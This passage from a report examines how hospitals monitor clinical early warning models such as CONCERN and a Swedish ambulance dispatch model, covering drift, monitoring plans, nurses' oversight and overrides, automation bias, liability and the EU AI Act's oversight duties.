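CONCERN depends on how far nurses' charting exceeds what the rules require, whereas most early warning scores depend on physiological measurements, which mean much the same from year to year. Rossetti gives the example of a nurse who checks a patient every two hours on a unit that requires checks every six. If the requirement or the method of recording changes, the same number of entries may mean something else. The developers built the model using data from 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019, so it learned the charting habits of those years.

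Hospitals have good reasons to change nurses' charting habits. Columbia University's project page, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, lists a study in which nurses made hundreds of manual entries in a 12-hour shift, or about one a minute. Rossetti, the model's lead developer, chairs the American Medical Informatics Association's initiative to reduce this burden, according to the association, and is therefore also working to change the kind of record the model reads.

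Three changes could plausibly alter the signal, though these are inferences from how the model works rather than findings:

- **Less required charting.** If a unit moves from checks every six hours to every eight, a routine day has three sets of vital signs instead of four. A slightly worried nurse who adds one set brings the total back to four, which the model learned to treat as normal. But fewer compulsory entries might also sharpen the signal, since more of the remaining ones would reflect a nurse's own decision.
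- **Automated charting.** A monitor that files vital signs every hour gives every patient 24 sets a day. Entries that once showed a nurse's decision would then show only that the monitor was connected.
- **Charting prompted by the icon.** Suppose eight sets of vital signs a day are enough to turn the icon red, and the ward's rule is to check every red patient every three hours. That rule produces eight sets a day, so the icon could stay red after the patient has recovered.

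Some nurses told Schwartz and colleagues that they had already changed their entries to influence the score. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, suggests that encouraging nurses to show their worry in this way might make the system more effective. That is possible, but a hospital that wanted a deliberate signal could get a clearer one by asking nurses to rate their worry, as Mayo Clinic did. Gleason also points out that charting varies between units and between nurses on the same unit, and that nurses on a hectic shift may enter vital signs long after taking them. These late entries could delay the score when the ward is busiest.

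The developers foresaw that their model might change the charting it relied on, so their original plan allowed a new version every three months. On the advice of the project's advisory board, they instead checked the model's performance at the first health system before launching at the second, concluded that it needed no update, and used one version throughout the trial. The result of that check is reassuring about the first months at one health system, but it doesn't show what would happen after several years or after a switch to automated charting.

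CONCERN's software also checks that every input is available and that the amount of data is in line with the past, and emails staff if there is a problem. The volume check should catch a new monitor that files vital signs every hour. It would probably miss extra charting prompted by red icons, because a few patients' entries would hardly change the total.

Researchers could use the trial's records to test for that loop. They could calculate the score for patients on the comparison units, where nobody saw an icon, and count the observations nurses made after the score first reached red. If nurses on CONCERN units made clearly more observations of similar patients, the icon would be influencing its own score. The extra checks might still be good care, but the next version of the model would have to allow for them.

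### How many hospitals monitor their models

Most American hospitals with predictive AI report some monitoring. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using such models in 2024. Of those, 79% evaluated or monitored models after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Regular checks seem unlikely at a hospital where that person doesn't know whether anyone checks the models.

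The survey grouped evaluation and monitoring together, so a hospital that checked a model once could count the same as one that checks every week. About half of the hospitals responded, and those that take monitoring seriously may have been more willing to do so. Developers seem to plan for monitoring much less often. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

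Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that American and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor models routinely.

### A monitoring plan

The hospital should write its plan before launch, while nobody yet has a reason to defend the results. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends that such a plan include baseline performance, the people responsible and the criteria for returning to an earlier version or retiring the tool. For a deterioration model, it might look like this, with limits that each hospital would need to adjust:

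| Measure | What to count | How often | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing, late or unusual values | Daily, by software | Twice the usual number missing |
| Alert rate | Alerts per 1,000 patient-days | Weekly | A week outside the range of past weeks |
| Response time | Minutes from alert to bedside check | Monthly | Fewer than 80% of checks on time |
| Missed cases | Deteriorations with no earlier alert, per 1,000 patient-days | Monthly | A rise too large to be chance |
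| Calibration | Predicted and actual rates, separately above and below the threshold | Quarterly | More events below the threshold than predicted |
| Subgroups | Missed cases and response times by age, sex, ethnicity and language | Yearly | A gap too large to be chance |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes extra reviews after an incident, a software update or a sudden change in performance. Predictions of deterioration on a ward can be checked against outcomes within a day or so. For slower outcomes, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

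Analysts must allow for chance when they compare monthly counts. The invented ward with 25 beds missed 8 deteriorations per 1,000 patient-days, or about 6 a month, and could easily miss 10 in a month with no change in the model. A hospital with 500 beds would miss about 120 a month at the same rate, and would rarely miss more than 150 by chance. Hospitals should therefore pool the counts from all their wards when looking for drift, then examine single wards if the total rises. Subgroups of patients also have few misses, so analysts need to count them over longer periods.

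If a model's formula is secret, analysts should also check it each month, which they can do by running the same 100 invented patients through it. If any scores change, either the vendor has altered the model or the hospital has altered the software that supplies its data, and someone should find out which before looking for drift among real patients.

The plan needs one named owner who can pause the alerts without waiting for a committee. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals said several bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four such bodies. Several reviewers can catch more problems, but each may assume another is monitoring the model.

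The owner also needs a stopping rule. If an important input fails, the hospital should switch off the alerts immediately and rely on NEWS2. If missed cases stay above the limit for two months and nobody finds a fault to repair, it should suspend the model and test it again in a silent trial. A low positive predictive value alone should not be enough to suspend the model, because the alerts may be working by prompting nurses to prevent the deterioration they predict. The hospital should still check response times, since nurses may stop answering alerts that seem false, even when their own care is the reason.

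### Estimating what would have happened without alerts

None of these measures shows directly whether the alerts are preventing deterioration. To learn that, a hospital has to estimate how flagged patients would have fared without the alerts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best method is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials are the standard, but note that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

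Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the observed figures instead:

true PPV = observed PPV − effect of the model / share of patients flagged

The model's effect is the change it causes in the share of all patients who deteriorate. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose that the alerts raise the share who get urgent treatment from 4% to 12%, and that treatment lowers the risk of those who get it by 25 percentage points. The effect is then −0.25 × (0.12 − 0.04) = −0.02. The observed positive predictive value is 0.20 and the share flagged is 0.10, so the true positive predictive value is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, or 40%.

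The arithmetic is easy, but the 25-point figure is hard to get because analysts have to account for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and they can't test whether they have. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas most early warning scores update at least every hour.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes judging the model on patients who had only standard care, which avoids estimating who gets treated. This works only if those patients are comparable with the rest. On a ward where nurses act on 90 of 100 alerts, the other 10 are probably for patients who looked well. Ansari and colleagues note that a related method became less effective in simulations as clinicians' trust in the model grew.

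Randomly withholding some alerts avoids these problems but puts patients at risk. At the invented ward's rate, a hospital with 500 beds would send about 1,650 alerts a month. Withholding 5% of them for a year would give a sample of almost 1,000 patients, enough to estimate a positive predictive value of 11% to within about 2 percentage points. If every 110 alerts prevent 1.2 emergencies, as assumed earlier for that ward, the hospital would also fail to prevent about 11 emergencies. Withholding alerts would be hard to defend for a model with good evidence of benefit, and easier for one that nobody has tested in a trial.

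Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold, as Stanford did, does not require withholding alerts, but it is informative only about patients near that score. A hospital could learn more by randomly assigning each ward one of two thresholds its clinicians consider equally reasonable. Patients with scores between the two would trigger an alert on some wards and not on others, and nobody would have to withhold an alert they believed a patient needed.

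## Oversight by nurses and responsibility for decisions

Monthly counts can show that a model is getting worse, but they can't catch an individual wrong score in time to protect the patient. Hospitals mostly rely on nurses to do that by checking the model's output and overruling it when it is wrong. To do this, nurses need information about the patient that didn't come from the model, time to use it, the authority to disagree, and feedback on whether their past disagreements were right.

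Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a disagreement between two nurses over how to respond to a sepsis alert. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in a Nevada emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the computer raised the alert. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

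Hart had information and time to act on it, but refusing meant defying a senior colleague. The dispute ended well because a doctor happened to be within earshot. This is Hart's own account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The alert may have been right, since a patient on dialysis can also have sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, and could do so without knowing the model's formula.

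### Which conditions survive opacity

A nurse at the bedside can gather independent information whether or not the model is opaque. The difficulty is knowing how much it should count. Suppose 16% of patients with a high score deteriorate, and patients who will deteriorate are half as likely as the others to look well when a nurse examines them. If this patient looks well, then

odds after the check = odds before the check × 1/2

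and the odds fall from 16:84 to 8:84, a risk of about 9%. A reassuring visit therefore justifies waiting and checking again soon, but not forgetting the alert.

The calculation is valid only if the nurse's finding is based on information the model has not already used. If the patient "looks well" because the pulse and breathing are normal, and the model already includes both, the risk is still 16%. A nurse who uses NEWS2 knows which observations the score includes. With an opaque model, the nurse needs at least a list of inputs to know which observations add information. Hospitals can usually get this list even when the formula is secret.

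Whether nurses have time to question a score depends far more on staffing than on the model, but the hospital's rules determine their authority to do so, and some hospitals seem to give them little. In a survey of nurses reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of those whose employers use automated predictions of outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Scores that staff had edited would be harder to validate, but a fixed score becomes a problem when it triggers an order and the nurse has nowhere to record an objection. Opacity also makes nurses' authority harder to use. With a points chart, a nurse can tell the doctor that two of the points are for oxygen the patient always uses at home, while an objection to an opaque score has to rest entirely on the patient's condition.

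Opacity weakens feedback to nurses more than it weakens other parts of oversight. A hospital can tell nurses how patients fared after each override without knowing how the model works. But a nurse who learns that a low score was wrong still doesn't know whether to distrust all low scores or only those for certain patients, such as those on dialysis.

### The Swedish dispatch trial

The MADLAD trial of the Swedish dispatch model measured how staff use an opaque score they are free to ignore. Spangler and colleagues ran it at two dispatch centres from February 2021 to December 2024. When an ambulance came free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher pressed a button, and the software randomly either marked the patient with the highest predicted risk or showed nothing. The dispatcher then chose who would get the ambulance after conferring with the nurses, who had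 independent information because they had taken the calls.

The researchers judged each choice by the vital signs that staff later measured, usually the ambulance crew. A choice counted as correct if the patient who got the first ambulance had the highest NEWS2 score or tied for it. The analysis covers 1,245 decisions about 2,764 patients:

| Who chose | Sickest patient put first |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 55.7% |
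| Staff without the model | 62.5% |
| Staff with the model | 68.3% |
| The model when confident, staff otherwise (estimate) | 71.8% |
| The model alone (estimate) | 72.2% |

When the screen marked the model's first choice of patient, staff sent the ambulance to that patient 80.9% of the time. Staff who couldn't see the mark picked the same patient 54.0% of the time, so the mark changed decisions.

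Whether it improved them is less certain. The gain of 5.8 percentage points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63. The researchers filled in missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they report that different random numbers could move the result to either side of the significance threshold. They had planned to collect 1,500 decisions but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Because that reason was unrelated to the results, stopping early shouldn't have biased them, but it reduced the trial's statistical power.

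Dispatchers also knew when they had the model's help, and some may have repeated a comparison when the software showed nothing. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because staff compared the same patients again before an ambulance had gone out, and 200 of those were in the group without the model. The ambulance crews didn't know which group a patient was in, which protects the measurement of vital signs from bias.

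The researchers retrained the model twice during the trial, first in December 2021, because the monitoring committee feared that its performance was slipping, and again in June 2024, when the other centre joined. They changed only the training data and found no decline between updates. But the trial tested a model that was kept up to date, so a hospital that installed one version and never retrained it could not count on the same result.

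Nobody measured whether patients fared better because of the model. In an unplanned analysis, staff with the model dispatched ambulances a median of 96 seconds after the comparison, against 202 seconds for staff without it. The difference could mean that the model helped staff settle long discussions, or that staff thought less about their choice.

### When an override is worth its cost

Staff overrode the model in 19.1% of decisions. Always following it would have raised accuracy from 68.3% to an estimated 72.2%. When staff overrode it, following the model would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than their own decisions were.

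Accuracy counts every wrong choice equally, however. In most of them a somewhat sicker patient waits a little longer. In a rare case the model might fail badly, for example because someone attached the call notes to the wrong patient. Overriding does more good than harm if

f × c × L > 0.039 × h

where f is the share of decisions in which the model fails badly, c is the share of those failures that staff catch, L is the harm of such a failure and h is the harm of an ordinary wrong choice. If the model failed badly once in 1,000 decisions, and each failure did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, staff would have to catch more than 39% of the failures to make up for their other overrides.

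The trial can't show whether they would. Its monitoring committee identified no safety incidents, but staff saw the model's choice in only 660 decisions. If failures occurred once in 1,000 decisions, there would be about an even chance of seeing none in 660. Trainers could measure c by adding invented cases with swapped notes to practice sessions and counting how many staff notice.

Staff could also choose their overrides better. The model was right more often when its confidence was high (78.5%) than when it was low (67.4%), yet staff followed it almost equally often in both cases. If they had followed its confident predictions and used their own judgement for the rest, they would have lost only 0.4 points compared with always following it. They would still have made about half of the decisions themselves, which would keep them in practice. To protect patients from rare failures, they would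 need permission to overrule a confident prediction when they have information the model lacks, such as that a caller can no longer finish a sentence.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a system's wrong advice or to overlook problems it fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both errors among users of older automated systems in aviation and monitoring. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A hospital therefore encourages nurses to agree with alerts if it lets them accept an alert with one click but requires a written justification to dismiss it.

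In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely and judged whether they were heading for an emergency. The experiment tested three tools that offered different combinations of recommendations and explanations. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary for nurse leaders, reports that accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60% and inaccurate ones made it much worse. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey argues that no algorithm will be perfect, so people and the algorithm together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly.

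Experienced ward nurses would probably do better than the participants, who were mostly students and couldn't visit the patients. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is consistent with this. Of the studies it reviewed, nine found automation bias, and five of those had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Experts doing their own kind of work showed much weaker bias or none.

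A model's advice can also mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with a model's advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with advice, they moved their estimate across an important threshold to agree with the model. The change was correct in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Time pressure did not make wrong changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The numbers are small, but they suggest that experts find it hard to tell from the advice alone when to accept it.

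One remedy is to withhold the model's advice when its prediction is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, in cases where the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians' treatment decisions were 62% accurate without help, 50% with the wrong advice and 55% when the software withheld uncertain predictions. Withholding almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment caused by the wrong advice. But it also led clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment, which is the error early warning systems are meant to prevent.

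Staff can also ignore good advice. Spangler and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial by Blomberg and colleagues, in which a model analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The model had no effect, which the researchers attributed to nurses not acting on its alerts. An article in American Nurse quotes a nurse, Maria, who began to delay her responses after three false alarms in a month.

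Nurses understandably learn from daily experience to dismiss alerts, even when the alerts are useful. With a positive predictive value of 16%, a nurse who assumed that every alert was false would be right about five times out of six. A nurse who answered two alerts a week would see a true one about every three weeks, and if the response prevented the predicted event, even that alert would look false. Hospitals can correct this impression by giving nurses hospital-wide figures that include patients whom staff treated in time because of an alert.

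### Who should receive the alert

Who receives an alert determines which of the four conditions hold. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee at RWJBarnabas sent alerts to the rapid response team, not the patient's own nurse or doctor, to reduce administrative work and avoid delays. The team receives each alert as a text message that includes the main reason for it. At Kaiser Permanente, a remote nurse screens the alerts before calling the hospital.

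The table compares the likely strengths and weaknesses of each arrangement. No trial has compared the three using the same model.

| | Bedside nurse | Remote nurse | Rapid response team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Sees the patient and knows how they were earlier | Mostly reads the record that the model has already used | Sees the patient, often for the first time |
| Time | Has to leave other patients | Protected | Protected unless two emergencies coincide |
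| Authority | Often has to persuade a doctor | Can call, but can't examine or treat | Can usually start urgent care |
| Feedback | Sees the patient for the rest of the shift | Sees many alerts, but patients only through the record | Sees what each visit finds |

The remote nurse's main weakness is a lack of independent information, so they should not be able to cancel an alert just because the record looks normal. Calling the bedside nurse solves this but takes up that nurse's time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on a Kaiser rapid response team in Modesto, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from the central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every alert, which pulls nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

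If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are far more precise than most early warning scores, perhaps because the remote nurses filter out many false ones. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a visit that is worthwhile on average may still be a mistake when it takes a nurse from a sicker patient. A better policy would let the nurse postpone a check for a stated reason or pass it to a colleague.

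A ward nurse should also know which virtual nurse is calling her. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park describe a fictional nurse who never learns the name or location of the virtual nurse who sends her to another room. Without that name, the ward nurse can't argue with the instruction, and nobody can later tell the virtual nurse whether the instruction was right.

When a model such as CONCERN computes its score from the bedside nurse's own charting, the alert should also go to someone who doesn't already know the nurse is worried.

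### When the model stays silent

A nurse may watch a patient less closely because no alert has come. At Kaiser, deaths among patients without alerts did not rise after the programme began, which is some reassurance. But Kaiser's ward staff never saw the scores, so a low score couldn't have made them less watchful. Showing a green icon beside low-risk patients on every patient list could have a different effect. Researchers could measure it by hiding those icons on some wards and comparing how often nurses visit low-risk patients there and on other wards.

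A low score could also lead doctors to discount a nurse's worry, which is good evidence. In *The fifth vital sign?*, a Mayo Clinic study, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) collected nurses' worry ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts and found that worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality* reports that nursing staff predicted which patients would die in hospital with an AUROC of 0.82, but estimated the actual risk poorly unless they had more than ten years' experience. A nurse's worry is therefore more useful for deciding whom to see first than for estimating how likely a patient is to die, which a well-calibrated model can help with.

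Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane. The doctors said that hearing a nurse was concerned mattered more to them than a points score. The nurses wanted scores to prompt critical thinking, and feared that strict protocols would replace it. The doctors' answers are encouraging, but what they say in an interview may differ from what they do on a night shift. They may also find a points score easier to put aside than a model reputed to outperform people.

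Hospitals can keep a model's score from influencing a nurse's judgement by asking the nurse to rate their worry about each patient at the start of a shift, before showing the score. If either a high score or a high worry rating then triggers a visit, the model can add patients to the visit list but can't remove any that a nurse has flagged. This takes extra time, because the score and the rating each produce their own false alarms.

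### Nurses' objections and the replies

Nursing organisations object to opaque models on accountability grounds. In May 2026 the American Nurses Association (2026) published the findings of a meeting of nursing leaders, who listed overreliance on AI and unclear liability among the main risks. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the leaders considered "black box" systems incompatible with professional accountability and held that nurses must understand how a system generates its outputs.

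Taken literally, this demand would rule out CONCERN, which uses nurses' own judgement and has the best trial evidence of any opaque score on hospital wards. It also goes beyond what the association once thought possible. *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Stokes, 2022), the association's position statement, noted that many health record systems use algorithms protected as trade secrets, which "makes expectations of transparency unrealistic", and that even disclosed algorithms are often too intricate for an ordinary person to follow. It would be more workable to require that nurses know what a score predicts, which data it uses, how often it is wrong and what they should do about it.

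Unions focus on evidence and working conditions. In a statement to the US Senate, Castillo, the leader of National Nurses United, objected that opaque algorithms were making clinical and employment decisions without a requirement for external validation. In the union's *Risky Business*, a colleague says that most companies offer no proof that their products are safe or effective. The complaint is fair for many tools but not all, and methods for testing opaque models exist. In the survey that Advisory Board reported, 60 per cent of nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

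Wells and Park, writing for the AI Now Institute in November 2026, add that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. They held focus groups with nurses, but for this claim they cite National Nurses United's survey and the Scientific American article, so they don't independently confirm either source. They argue more broadly that technical benchmarks can't show whether a tool is good, because the tool also changes nurses' work and who has power over that work.

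*AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) gives some support to that concern. In this September 2026 survey, 65% of respondents said AI tracked their behaviour. This is a problem for oversight, because feedback requires a record of when nurses followed or overruled the model. If managers use that record to judge individuals, nurses are safest always agreeing with the model. Hospitals should therefore use the record to improve the tool and its training, and keep it out of performance reviews. The same applies to CONCERN's inputs, which are a detailed record of how nurses work.

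Hospitals and developers reply that their tools only support clinicians. Hart's hospital would not discuss the case but told Scientific American that AI does not supersede its staff's judgement. Kaiser Permanente said that decisions remain with care teams and that it tests and monitors its systems. Epic pointed to studies in which its sepsis model improved outcomes, and to the model's second version. RWJBarnabas and its lawyers wrote formal guidelines stating that AI does not replace a physician's own assessment. Under such policies, nurses have real authority only if they can count on the hospital's support when they overrule an alert in good faith.

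Nurses' objections proved well founded at UC Davis Health in California. In 2023 the hospital began testing BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a cancer ward. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, found its alerts vague and wanted to know how quickly nurses had to respond. Managers said the device could help detect bleeding in the brain. Beebe objected that vital signs change late in such a stroke, after signs like slurred speech that the sensor couldn't detect. The hospital dropped BioButton after about a year because the device had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

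Beebe could make this argument without the algorithm because she knew the three inputs and how the illness develops. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told Scientific American that his team had at first included doctors but no nurses. He now advises hospitals to ask nurses first and to believe them when they disagree with doctors.

### Who answers for a wrong or missed alert

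The American Nurses Association's *Responsibility and Accountability for Nursing Practice*, part of its 2025 code of ethics, states that nurses are accountable for their practice, including decisions not to act, "even in instances of system or technology failure". Under the code, an institution may sometimes share the responsibility. ANA-New York (2026) calls the nurse "the last line of defense" and compares a doubtful AI output to a doctor's order that seems wrong, which a nurse has a duty to question.

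The comparison works for a false alert, because the nurse can examine the patient and see that something doesn't fit. It fails when the model misses a patient, because the nurse gets no alert to question. Even with a false alert, the nurse can't get an explanation for an opaque score, as they could from a doctor whose order they challenged.

The code is right that nurses answer for their own decisions, but it would be unfair to make them answer for a score whose errors they had no way to detect. A reasonable principle is that people should answer for what they could have prevented. It would divide responsibility roughly as follows, although courts may decide differently:

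| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| A nurse ignored a true alert without checking the patient | The nurse, and the hospital if it sent more alerts than staff could handle |
| Staff followed a protocol that was plainly unsafe for this patient | The staff who could see the danger, and the hospital that enforced the protocol |
| The model missed a patient, and the nurse then skipped the usual checks | The nurse, and the hospital if it had told staff to rely on low scores |
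| The model missed a patient who had all the usual checks | The hospital if it chose the threshold carelessly, otherwise perhaps nobody |
| The score used missing or wrongly converted data | Whoever runs the data feed |
| The formula had a fault that testing should have found | The vendor, and the hospital if it skipped local validation |

A single missed deterioration does not prove that anyone was at fault. A model with a sensitivity of 60% misses 40% of deteriorating patients, and the hospital accepted that rate when it set the alert threshold. The hospital must show that the threshold was reasonable and that nurses had time to make their ordinary checks.

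A vendor that keeps its formula secret should accept liability for faults that inspection would have revealed, because no one else can inspect it. If the vendor publishes the formula, hospitals and outside researchers can also look for faults, and they share the blame for missing an obvious one. Hospitals could write the vendor's liability into their contracts. They could also agree to defend nurses who followed hospital policy, since Pennic reports concern that unclear standards put nurses' licences at risk.

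Good records make it easier to apply any of these rules. For each alert, the hospital should keep the score, the model version, the inputs the model used, the time the alert arrived and what the nurse found. Without the inputs, an investigator may be unable to tell a nurse's mistake from a fault in the data.

### Oversight duties in European law

One factor in American device law is whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority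 and support.

The Act explicitly requires authority, and "support" could be read to include enough time. It does not list independent information or feedback on past decisions among these duties, so a hospital could meet the wording with a trained nurse who sees only the score and never learns what happened to the patients. The Act doesn't require developers to publish a formula, and it doesn't settle who pays when a patient is harmed. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the Act requires monitoring and traceability but leaves open how people and AI systems share responsibility. It also argues that hospitals must maintain their specialists' skills, because specialists can't check a machine's judgements if they no longer practise making them.

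None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage and deciding who gets an ambulance first. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which probably include ward early warning scores sold as medical devices. European hospitals that install a score before then can still demand these features in their contracts.

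### What patients should be told

Patients can't object to a score they don't know about. The American Nurses Association's *Considerations Related to Ethics, Technology, and Policy* notes that it is not always clear when AI is collecting or using data, which makes it hard for nurses and patients to opt out.

Some patients decline when they have the choice. In the Swedish trial, the researchers wrote to patients afterwards and let them withdraw. They had to drop 250 of 1,495 decisions (17%) because at least one of the patients involved withdrew. Since each decision involved two or more people, the share of patients who withdrew was much lower, perhaps 8%. Those patients may have objected to being in a study rather than to the model.

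The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a system on the Act's own list of high-risk uses helps to make a decision about them. People seriously affected by such a decision will also be able to ask what part the system played and what the main reasons were. A patient waiting for an ambulance would therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than a ward patient whose score comes from a medical device, but hospitals have no good reason to treat the two differently.

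On admission, a nurse could explain in a few sentences that a computer uses the patient's record to estimate their risk of getting worse, that the estimate can be too high or too low, and that staff will keep up their usual checks whatever the score. Patients should be able to have the score hidden from staff, after hearing that this may mean fewer early visits. If staff use the score to decide who gets a scarce bed, patients should be told this and the name of the doctor who made the decision.

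The nurse should also ask the patient and family to speak up when something seems wrong, even if nobody else looks worried, because they may have noticed something that the nurse doesn't know and that isn't in the model's data.
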